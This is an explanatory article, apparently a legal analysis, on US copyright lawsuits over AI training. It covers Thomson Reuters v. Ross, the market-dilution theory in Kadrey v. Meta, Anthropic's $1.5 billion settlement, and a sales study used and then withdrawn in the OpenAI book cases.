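Both courts held it against Ross that it had an alternative to copying. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) note that Bibas found the fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross could have developed its product without infringing. This is a good reason to say Ross should not have copied, but it makes it less certain that the copying caused the loss of customers.

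Ross could have tested this by commissioning new memos written without the headnotes, training a second version of the program on them, and asking lawyers to rate both versions' answers without knowing which was which. Equal ratings would suggest that the headnotes had not made the product more attractive. Because the headnotes saved work, Ross would also have needed to show that it could have launched at about the same time and price without them. The result might still have hurt Ross by confirming that it hadn't needed to copy the headnotes.

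### Why the proof was unusually easy

Few plaintiffs suing chatbot makers will have evidence this good. The headnotes came from a single source, and Ross had ordered the memos made from them. The memos showed what their writers had copied, and Ross was selling its product to Westlaw's customers.

A novelist suing a chatbot company may have to find her book among millions of others. She can't point to customers who switched from her novels to the chatbot, as a law firm might switch from one legal research subscription to another. Her readers may use the chatbot mainly for work emails and still buy novels, and the company probably never advertised it as a replacement for hers.

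The Third Circuit emphasised that Ross's system was not generative and described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow ruling and wrote in its brief, "This is not a generative AI case", as Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports. The decision also binds only the federal courts within the Third Circuit, while many of the largest suits over generative AI are in New York and California.

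### Two readings of the ruling

Lawyers nevertheless expect parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for copyright owners, welcomed the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the court's reasoning should concern defendants in generative AI cases.

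Parts of the opinion support him. Developers of generative models also argue that training is an intermediate step and that users rarely see the copied works. The Third Circuit focused instead on the purpose of the finished product. If a company trains a model on news articles and sells news summaries to the same readers, a publisher could argue that the two products have the same purpose. The comparison is much weaker for a general chatbot, which people use for many things that no single plaintiff sells.

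The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, supported Ross on appeal in a brief (Authors Alliance, 2025). *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), whose full title includes "The Court Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use", objects to the decision on both originality and fair use.

Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to state the underlying fact or idea. Otherwise, the first person to write it down could stop others from stating it. Bibas had rejected the merger argument because there are many ways to express a point of law. Authors Alliance argued in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) that he had misunderstood the rule. The group found it nearly impossible to see creativity in any individual headnote, since headnotes copy the words of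 opinions and paraphrase facts.

If the group is right, Thomson Reuters's strong evidence of copying proves only that Ross copied material anyone may use. But that argument is hard to make about the 2,243 headnotes, because Bibas had selected them for their differences from the opinions. Each headnote's point could be made in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's. The argument is stronger for headnotes that follow the opinion closely, including the verbatim ones on which the Third Circuit did not rule.

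After Bibas's 2025 ruling, the Authors Alliance warned in comments quoted by Project DISCO that his reasoning could influence other judges, even though the case did not involve generative AI. Like the Copyright Alliance, it thinks the reasoning may spread, but it regards this as a danger.

Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

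## Kadrey v. Meta: market dilution argued without evidence

A novelist usually can't name a product that has taken her customers, as Thomson Reuters could, but she may fear that chatbots will let people produce novels so quickly that fewer readers buy hers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco thought this kind of harm would often defeat a fair use defence. But on 25 June 2025 he ruled that Meta's training was fair use, because the thirteen authors who sued presented no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books would hurt sales of their own.

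The authors who sued Meta included the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. According to Judge Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from shadow libraries, websites that offer books for free regardless of copyright, and used them to train its Llama language models. Meta had first tried to license books from publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the publishers generally didn't hold the rights to license books for AI training, and Meta gave up after confirming that the shadow library LibGen had most of the books certain publishers could offer.

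Meta did not dispute the copying, so the ruling depended on fair use. Chhabria found that the first factor strongly favoured Meta, because people read novels for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate text and write code. He held that the authors could overcome that only by winning "decisively" on the fourth factor, the effect on the market.

### Copied passages and lost licence fees

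If Llama could reproduce the authors' books, people might read them there instead of buying them. Both sides hired experts to test whether it could. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data and never got more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert tested the Llama model most prone to repeating its training data and got 50 tokens in 60 per cent of her tests. She conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

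Fifty tokens is 0.05 per cent of a 100,000-token novel. Chhabria compared this with the Google Books case, in which an appeals court allowed a search tool that could show users scattered snippets adding up to 16 per cent of a book. He concluded that Llama's output was too small to affect sales. The finding covers only the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues extracted almost all of the first Harry Potter novel from a Llama model, but J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff.

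The plaintiffs relied mainly on a different harm, the loss of fees for licensing their books as training data. The two sides argued at length about whether a market for such licences existed or was likely to develop, but Chhabria held that it made no difference. He refused to count lost licensing fees for any transformative use, because counting them would make the fourth factor circular. Judge Bibas had counted the market for training data in *Ross*, but he had also found that Ross's use was not transformative, so the two rulings can be reconciled.

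### How training could dilute a market

That left market dilution, the theory that a model trained on books harms their market by making a flood of competing books possible. It has five steps:

1. A developer trains a model on copyrighted books.
2. The training makes the model better at writing long, readable text.
3. People use the model to produce large numbers of competing books.
4. Readers buy some of these books instead of the originals, or never notice the originals among them.
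5. Authors earn less and have less reason to write.

AI-generated books can dilute the market without copying a sentence from existing ones. Chhabria expected the harm to vary a great deal. He thought AI-generated books would probably not take many sales from Agatha Christie but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He also thought news articles and gardening guides were more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. This reasoning did not favor the plaintiffs, most of whom were famous.

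Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but developers did not train them on copyrighted books. Suppose a romance writer sold 10,000 copies a year before chatbots and sells 7,000 now. If chatbots trained without copyrighted books would have reduced her sales to 7,600, the copying caused 600 of her 3,000 lost sales. There was plenty of evidence that training on books improves a model's creativity and its ability to write long texts, but nobody had estimated how many sales writers lost because of that improvement.

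An author claiming market dilution does not have to show that training on her own book caused it. Under the fourth fair use factor, courts consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so the relevant comparison is with a model trained without copyrighted books in general, not just without hers. Dai and Gifford found that removing one artist's work from the training data often leaves a model's output almost unchanged, but that finding would not defeat a dilution claim.

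### Four unanswered questions

The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. When they responded to Meta's motion, they referred briefly to an expert report that cited articles about AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria said this left four questions open:

- Can Llama produce such books, or will it soon be able to? Some other model might have written the ones on Amazon.
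- What kinds of books are they, and do they compete with these authors' memoirs, short stories and non-fiction?
- How much do they reduce sales of the books they compete with, and is the effect likely to grow?
- How would the threat to the authors' sales differ if developers could not copy their books?

Meta's expert compared book sales before and after the release of Llama 3 in April 2024. He found no discernible effect on the authors' books or on other books in the training data. The comparison is weak evidence about dilution because it covers only a short period after the release of one model, when people could already write with several others, and it doesn't test what better models might do later. But the authors had no sales study of their own. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York have since brought such a study to court.

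Chhabria was more interested in the theory than the authors' lawyers were. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) reports that he repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI-generated content could flood the market. By then the period for gathering evidence on the authors' own claims had ended.

### Losing without the burden of proof

Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and would have kept it at trial, but once it offered its sales study, the authors had to answer with evidence of their own. Chhabria wrote that the fourth factor would have gone to a jury if the authors had presented "any evidence that a jury could use to find in their favor". Because they offered only speculation, he found no factual dispute for a jury to settle.

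The plaintiffs argued that Judge Chhabria could infer the harm without data, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). In that case a website let people download whole books for free, so the court only had to infer that some of them would do this instead of paying. Chhabria replied that dilution required a much longer series of inferences. Llama would have to be able to write competing books, and people would have to use it to do so. Readers would have to choose those books over human-written ones, and over the plaintiffs' books in particular. Llama would also have to be meaningfully better at writing such books because of its training on copyrighted material. If each of these five steps were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

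There is still a good argument that Chhabria let Meta off too easily. He accepted that Meta had not ruled out future harm, which he thought was likely. Another judge might have decided that a short sales study was too little to meet Meta's burden, and left the question for trial. Chhabria relied on William Patry's view, in a copyright treatise, that the fourth factor should favour a defendant who offers evidence of no harm if the plaintiff offers no empirical evidence in reply, but he admitted that the result might be "in significant tension with reality".

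He also stressed that his ruling was narrow. Because the case was not yet a class action, the ruling on training bound only the thirteen authors. In his view, it meant only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered the evidence for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful.

### Alsup and the schoolchildren

Better evidence would not have helped the authors before Judge William Alsup of the same court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he had considered similar claims by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing books, and held that copyright law does not treat such competition as harm. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from a complaint about "training schoolchildren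 to write well". In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works, not to protect authors from competition.

Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time a human writer would need. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* makes the same objection. This does not fully answer Alsup, because if competition from non-infringing books is not a legal harm, more of it isn't one either. A better answer is that a child can learn from a book without anyone copying it, whereas a developer has to copy the book to train on it. The teacher therefore needs no fair use defence, so a court does not have to consider how her pupils will affect the market.

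### The Copyright Office and the objections

The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, supported the theory before Chhabria did. On 9 May 2025 it released an early version of its report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. In a passage reproduced in *US Copyright Office draft on AI training is sparking controversy*, the office acknowledged that dilution was "uncharted territory". But it pointed out that the fourth factor refers to any "effect" on the market, and argued that the speed and scale of AI generation create a serious risk that authors will face more competition for sales and that readers will have more trouble finding their books.

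The Copyright Office's report on AI training has limited legal weight. The office had not published a final version when Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026) appeared, and the law firm explains that even a final version would not bind judges, though it might persuade them.

Meta and a group of law professors supporting it argued that a model's outputs matter under the fourth factor only if they infringe copyright themselves. Matthew Sag had taken the same position in a 2024 article, *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*. Chhabria answered that a reader who buys an AI-generated romance instead of a human-written one has replaced one with the other, even if the two share no sentences. He considered this a form of market substitution, which the Supreme Court has said is the only harm that counts under the factor. He distinguished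 it from a harsh review, which may reduce demand for a book but doesn't replace it.

Meta also relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), which Alsup cited too. Accolade, a video game company, copied Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit allowed this even though Accolade's games would compete with Sega's. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* describes Alsup's view of competition as consistent with that decision. Chhabria thought the cases were different because Accolade only wanted the functional parts of the code, while a language model learns from word choice and word order, which authors use to express ideas.

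A model that writes a new romance may take mostly style and genre conventions from the old ones it was trained on, and Chhabria himself noted that copyright does not protect style. His market dilution theory is still coherent, because the copying at issue is of whole books for training, and the fourth fair use factor concerns the market effect of that copying. But the theory lets authors object to competition that would be legal from a human writer who had learned from the same books.

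Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025) called the market dilution theory untested, and Meta argued that this sort of harm had never made a difference in a fair use case. Chhabria explained that earlier cases usually compared an original with one later work, which could take only a few sales from the original unless it was close to a copy. A model can generate millions of works, and the Supreme Court has said that fair use should take account of significant changes in technology.

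### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training, but not on how it had acquired many of its books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to use for training. He held that building this library was a separate use and was not fair. Proving the harm did not require a sales study, because each pirated copy took the place of one that Anthropic could have bought. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages, and allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

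The authors could also ask for statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the possible range as $200 to $150,000 per work. The final list contained 482,460 works, so Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per work and about $72 billion at the maximum. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that the company had spoken of "inordinate pressure" to settle and of damages above $1 trillion, which is roughly $150,000 for each of seven million copies.

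Anthropic asked Alsup to halt the case while it sought an appeal. He refused in an August 2025 order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), with the trial less than four months away. Later that month, the parties agreed that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, and destroy the pirated files. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

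The authors could identify the works from ordinary records. Anthropic had downloaded the books with catalogues of their titles, authors and ISBNs, which the lawyers could match to copyright registrations. The class included only books registered by certain deadlines. Martínez-Olguín turned down requests to add other books, but their copyright owners can still sue separately.

The payment did not compensate class members for anything a model did. In the settlement agreement, Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released language models had been trained on any part of the two pirate libraries covered by the deal. Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training, but kept any claims about what its models had produced.

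Authors who seek statutory damages don't have to prove loss, but they still have to prove infringement, so other authors can use this route only if the fair use defense fails. Chhabria treated Meta's downloading as a step towards training, so he found it was fair use too. Meta says the two rulings differ because, unlike Anthropic, it had no general-purpose library.

### Waiting for the Ninth Circuit

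The settlement sets no precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against it, but an appeal over a settlement's fairness is unlikely to test Alsup's view of competition.

The *Kadrey* plaintiffs could appeal on dilution, but they have put it off. In June 2026 they asked Chhabria to let them appeal only the downloading question to the Ninth Circuit early, and reserved the right to appeal on dilution later (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit*, 2026). In its opposition, Meta (2026) complained that they wanted to send the appeals court an easy question and leave the harder ones for later.

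Chhabria refused permission for an interlocutory appeal in July. He wrote in his order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), that a final judgment should come soon in at least one of the cases against Meta before him. The Ninth Circuit could then consider the main questions about AI training together, in a "tidy package".

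The magazine publisher Entrepreneur Media brought one of the related cases. Chhabria had suggested that magazine articles could lose much of their market to AI, so a magazine publisher may be better placed to show dilution than a famous novelist, but it would still have to establish which articles Meta used. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing at which copyright plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

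## The OpenAI litigation in New York: a market-dilution study goes to court

Judge Chhabria ruled against the authors in *Kadrey* partly because nobody had measured what AI-generated books did to their sales. In July 2026 four researchers published a large study of that question. In September, authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York relied on it when they asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule for them without a trial. By 6 October they had withdrawn it and Stein had barred them from citing it.

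*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that books containing AI text were taking a growing share of self-published fiction sales on Amazon. In most genres, human-written books released in 2025 earned less at launch than those released in 2023. These findings are good evidence that AI-written novels now compete with human-written ones, but weaker evidence that they caused the fall in earnings. The study also doesn't connect the fall to OpenAI or to any author who sued.

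### Measuring the market

One of the five biggest publishers gave the researchers daily sales figures, prices and sales ranks for about 500,000 titles, which make up roughly 95 per cent of the e-book copies sold on Amazon. The researchers listed the self-published genre novels published between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding any that never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million because those had almost no sales. They drew 15,000 of the remaining novels at random, in proportion to the size of each genre, and 14,419 of these had usable sales data. They tracked sales until the end of June 2026.

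They got the full text of each book from its author, a library or Amazon, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram divides a text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is:

AI score = 100 × passages not labelled "Human Written" ÷ all passages

A novel with 60 of its 200 passages flagged scores 30 per cent. The researchers counted a score above 25 per cent as "substantial" AI text, any other score above zero as "light", and zero as none.

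Pangram measured a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent in its own tests. If each of a novel's 200 passages independently had that chance of being falsely flagged, about 8 per cent of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage and be placed in the light group. Almost none would have 25 per cent of their passages flagged, so the substantial group should contain few entirely human novels, provided the rate holds for genre fiction.

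The 25 per cent cutoff is arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change the pattern. With a 10 per cent cutoff, the substantial group makes up 24.9 per cent of books and earns 15.2 per cent of revenue. With a 50 per cent cutoff, the figures are 15.0 and 7.1 per cent. A lawyer could still object to calling all these books AI-generated, since a person may have written most of a novel that scores 30 per cent.

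The table gives each group's share of the market around the time of release.

| Detected AI text | Books | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text sold worse than average, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in spring 2026. The most successful of these books sold 80,431 copies for a total of $643,000. AI-generated books clearly compete with human-written ones in this market, which was a question Chhabria had raised.

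The table also allows a rough estimate of the damage. If every copy of a substantially AI-written book replaced a copy of another book in the sample, the other books sold about 12 per cent fewer copies at launch than they otherwise would have. The loss would be smaller if some buyers would otherwise have bought an older book or nothing, and larger if the number of new titles made readers give up looking for good ones.

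According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, Reimers and Waldfogel's 2026 report for the National Bureau of Economic Research also found that books flagged as AI sold relatively poorly and got lower ratings, and that new releases had almost tripled since 2022. Reimers and Waldfogel tested only 1,000-word previews, so they could have missed AI text later in a book, and they studied how the flagged books performed rather than what happened to other books. OpenAI could use their result to argue that readers don't want AI books. But total sales can be large even if each book sells poorly, since 10,000 books that sell 50 copies each sell 500,000 copies in total.

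### Why revenue per book fell by half

The study's most striking numbers compare the first quarter of 2023 with the first quarter of 2026. The number of books that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell to less than half its starting level:

8.9 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 0.46, or 46 per cent

Much of this drop could come from how the researchers built the sample. It contains only books released since January 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter. Three years later, it also contained thousands of older books, and most novels sell best when they are new.

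Suppose writers release 100 novels every quarter, and nobody uses AI. Each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 novels are on sale. The 100 new ones earn $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $240,000. Average earnings per novel have fallen from $1,000 to about $262, or 26 per cent of the original figure, even though no author is worse off than before.

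The real figures contain some evidence of a flood. The catalogue grew 38.3-fold over the 13 quarters, whereas a steady rate of release would have made it grow 13-fold. Writers therefore released about three times as many books per quarter, on average, as in the first quarter. The 46 per cent figure can't separate the effect of those extra books from the effect of age.

### Comparing books at launch

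To remove the effect of a book's age, Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured what each book earned from pre-orders and its first 90 days or so on sale. They compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025. Among books that sold at least one copy, average launch revenue fell in six of the eight genre groups.

That average could have fallen simply because many poorly selling AI books had entered the market, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only books with no detected AI text. Launch revenue fell in seven of the eight groups. It rose by 35 per cent in the eighth, fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text had arrived last and spread least. The researchers argue that a general market decline is therefore an unlikely explanation.

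This is much better evidence than the 46 per cent figure, but other explanations are possible. Launch revenue rose in 2024 before it fell, even though AI books were already spreading. Human authors may also have released more books, or readers may have cut their spending on particular genres. The rise in one group could reflect a fashion for fantasy.

The mix of writers in the "no AI" group may also have changed. Suppose three novelists earn $6,000, $3,000 and $3,000 from a launch, an average of $4,000. If the first starts using AI, her next book no longer counts in the group and the average falls to $3,000, although nobody has lost a sale. The study found that many authors had taken up AI, but it didn't compare the launch earnings of the same human writers over time.

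The researchers also compared genres month by month according to how common books with substantial AI text were. They ranked the sampled books in each genre by sales and looked at the top 25. Other books held about 88 per cent of these places where such books were rarest and about 63 per cent where they were most common. Some of this difference arises simply because there are more AI books. If they grow from 10 to 30 per cent of a catalogue and buyers choose at random, the other books will lose about 20 percentage points of their share of the top places. The number of places is also fixed at 25, so a lost place doesn't measure how many sales an author lost.

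The pattern was stronger in genres with more books in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that lets readers borrow books. In those genres, human-only books had a smaller lead in sales share over substantially AI-written ones, by 8.5 percentage points. This is consistent with dilution, because borrowed books compete for subscribers' reading time, but the researchers describe all their comparisons as associational and don't treat this one as proof of cause.

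A better test would follow the same human authors from before AI books arrived. If their launch revenue fell by 20 per cent in genres that AI books reached early and by 5 per cent in genres they reached late, the 15-percentage-point difference would be a reasonable first estimate of AI's effect.

### From the market to OpenAI

Even a perfect estimate of that effect would not show how much of it OpenAI caused. The study uses Pangram to estimate whether AI wrote a passage, but it doesn't identify which model did. The New York book cases concern seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, the newest released in 2024. The study covers novels published up to March 2026, by which time writers could choose among many companies' models. One of its opening examples is a romance writer who reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year. For her, it cites a *New York Times* article headlined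 "The New Fabio Is Claude", which refers to Anthropic's model.

This gap matters less for fair use than it would for calculating damages. The fourth factor considers the effect of widespread conduct of the same kind, so OpenAI can't avoid it simply by blaming competitors that also trained on books.

The authors suing OpenAI also need to show that training on copyrighted books caused the flood of new books on Amazon, since writers might have produced it using models trained without copyrighted books. The study does not compare the two kinds of model.

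The study includes a test of how much successful AI novels have in common with existing books. The researchers looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. These phrases made up 45.0 per cent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, and 37.7 per cent in the 50 top-earning human-written books. In a separate sample of 200 award-winning and nominated books, they made up 19.1 per cent.

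This suggests that successful AI novels draw more heavily on phrases found in other books. But human bestsellers have most of the same overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure can't establish copying from any particular title. It also can't show how many fewer copies the AI novels would have sold if the models had never trained on those books.

### From the market to one author

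The study covers self-published genre fiction, whereas the plaintiffs include George R. R. Martin, Jodi Picoult and the biographer Stacy Schiff. Martin writes fantasy, which belongs to the only group of genres in which human-written books earned more at launch in 2025 than in 2023. The study contains no evidence that he lost any sales.

A self-published romance writer would be in a better position, but her evidence would still be only an average. Suppose 1,000 writers each earned $5,000 from a launch in 2023, and the average is now $4,500. Every writer may have lost $500, or 100 may have lost the full $5,000 and the rest nothing. Her own sales may have fallen because of a bad review or a dull cover. Plaintiffs in drug cases face a similar difficulty with specific causation.

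How much this matters depends on what she has to prove. If she wants compensation for her actual losses, she needs a figure for those losses, though statutory damages don't require one. The fourth fair use factor doesn't require an exact loss either. But the Copyright Act refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", so a fall in the average earnings of other people's novels is indirect evidence about the market for hers.

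### The study goes to court

In early September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment. The Class Plaintiffs (2026), a group of authors and the Authors Guild, sought a ruling on 194 books. Their brief cited research by Chakrabarty and colleagues finding that AI books had a "depressive effect" on sales of human-authored ones. The researchers use those words, but they also warn that they observed associations, not causes.

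OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to exclude the paper and a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, an expert for the authors. Chakrabarty was also an expert for the authors, and the companies claimed that the authors' lawyers had funded the paper. The authors and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations. On 2 October the authors told the court that they would no longer rely on the paper.

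Stein granted the companies' request four days later in a single paragraph. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report and bars them from relying* (2026) reports that he did so "without opposition" and did not address the funding dispute. He did not find the study unreliable, and the order covers only the authors' class cases, so plaintiffs elsewhere can still try to use the study.

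They would then have to satisfy Rule 702. A judge would probably ask why the headline comparison starts with an almost empty catalogue, and whether Pangram's error rate holds for novels. The other side would want to check the calculations, but the researchers' agreement with the publisher forbids them to release the sales data, so a court might have to order its disclosure. The publisher's industry also has a stake in the result. The study therefore needs close examination, but its launch comparisons seem strong enough to deserve a hearing.

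### What evidence of harm remains

The authors still have sales evidence, but the public can't see most of it. Their brief gives AI-generated content's share of new books, but the figure is blacked out in the court's public copy. The brief also cites research that found new releases surged after ChatGPT appeared. The Authors Guild says both sides finished gathering evidence in the summer, so the withdrawn study may be hard to replace.

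The authors also quote Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired to improve its models' writing. He described the displacement of authors as "acceptable economic disruption", and in 2025 he posted that his "research mission" was to have GPT write the last two books of Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire* series. These remarks are useful evidence of what OpenAI's employees hoped or expected the models to do, but they don't show that readers bought the results.

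Two of the authors' other claims of harm don't depend on dilution. They argue that each book OpenAI downloaded from the shadow library LibGen replaced a copy it could have bought. They also claim lost fees for licensing their books as training data, which are easier to assign to one author than a share of a market-wide decline. The Copyright Alliance supports them with examples of licensing deals. Sag replies in his brief that a deal for access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, doesn't prove a broader market for training rights.

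OpenAI (2026) argues that the authors have suffered no meaningful harm and continue to sell their books successfully. It says that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversation logs (seven in every ten million) reproduced text from their books, typically a few dozen words. The figure is good evidence against a claim that people read the books inside ChatGPT, but not against a claim of dilution. On dilution, OpenAI mainly argues that copyright law doesn't protect authors from competition by new works that copy nothing.

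The companies carry the burden of proving fair use, so the authors say they are entitled to win if the companies lack evidence on an essential point. But Meta carried the same burden in *Kadrey* and won.

### The government's objection

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, urged Stein to treat AI training as fair use. It addressed the *New York Times*'s claims but said the same arguments applied to authors. It warned that requiring licences would weaken American AI companies and leave the market to the few that could afford them.

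The government also called Chhabria's reasoning about the fourth factor "deeply flawed". *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarises its two reasons. First, courts have had to assess each use of a work separately since *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), so the government says harm from a model's outputs should not count in a ruling on training. Second, it says a new book in the same genre as an old one does not cause the kind of harm that copyright law recognises unless the two are substantially similar.

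The argument about separate uses is less convincing than it looks. If a model can write competing novels because it was trained on novels, the competition is an effect of the training, even if writing the novels is a separate use. The government also relies on outputs when they help its case, as when it praises the scientific breakthroughs that language models have made possible. If a court counts those benefits of training, it is hard to see why it should ignore the harms.

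The objection about genre is stronger, because the same competition would be lawful if it came from a human novelist.

The Copyright Office had taken the opposite view of dilution in 2025. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the Justice Department's filing surprised key agencies. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, calls the filing a "huge victory" for OpenAI but notes that Judge Stein is free to ignore it. He adds that no ruling has yet depended on the dilution theory, since Chhabria endorsed it in a case that Meta won.

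### Collective harm and individual rights

Stein also received 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted by people and groups outside the case. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) reports that 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 supported the defendants and eight supported neither. At least 44 discussed market dilution.

On the authors' side, the Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to books "built on the backs of their own works". Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that better models would make genre novelists more worried about "us substituting for them on Amazon". The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, argued in support of the news publishers that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. This may be the plaintiffs' best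 reply to the charge that they fear competition, because a company that doesn't pay for its materials has an advantage over one that does.

On the other side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that copyright law gives Julia Quinn no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers buy them instead of her *Bridgerton* novels. Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition" and warned that a rule made for AI would not stay limited to AI. A court that accepted the theory might later have to apply it to a human writer who copied books for research and then wrote many popular novels of her own.

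Sag, who supported neither side, argues that individual rights are a poor fit for the "speculative collective harms" called market dilution. For example, two romance writers might each lose 200 sales to AI novels. If the developer trained on the first writer's books but not the second's, only the first has a copyright claim, even though they suffered the same loss for the same reason. A third writer whose books were copied but who lost no sales would also have a claim. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the second writer has none, noting that competition without copying is not infringement.

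Winning wouldn't necessarily help the first writer either, because a model retrained without her novels would probably write romances just as well.

Sag's point is a good reason to doubt that copyright lawsuits can compensate the people whom dilution hurts. It is a weaker reason to leave dilution out of the fourth factor, because courts use that factor to help decide whether the copying was fair, not how to divide the money. If courts counted only harm they could trace to one book, a developer that copied every book might look less harmful than one that copied a single book and competed with it directly.

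A class action can combine many small claims, but each member still needs a valid claim, and lawyers would have to account for differences among novelists, biographers and historians. Stein had not yet certified the authors' class by 20 November 2026, when Kang was writing. Congress could instead create a collective payment scheme that doesn't require tracing individual losses. The Justice Department notes in its statement that the President has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, though without deciding when developers would need a licence.

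Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* that the last briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow. If Stein decides that dilution is not a legal harm, the sales evidence on that point won't matter unless an appeals court disagrees. If he decides that it is, he must consider whether the authors have enough evidence without the study to put the question to a jury.

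## Concord v. Anthropic and the ChatGPT logs: experts and samples of outputs

Most evidence of what a chatbot writes for its users is in the developer's logs. The logs are too large to read in full, and most of the conversations have nothing to do with the lawsuit. Experts therefore search a sample and use it to estimate what the rest contain. Judges in two disputes, one in California over song lyrics and one in New York over news articles, have had to decide how large the sample should be and who may examine it.

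### No injunction without proof of irreparable harm

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 499 songs. They alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on the lyrics and that Claude reproduced them when asked. They also requested a preliminary injunction, an order that applies during a case, to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics. To get it, they had to show they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later make up for.

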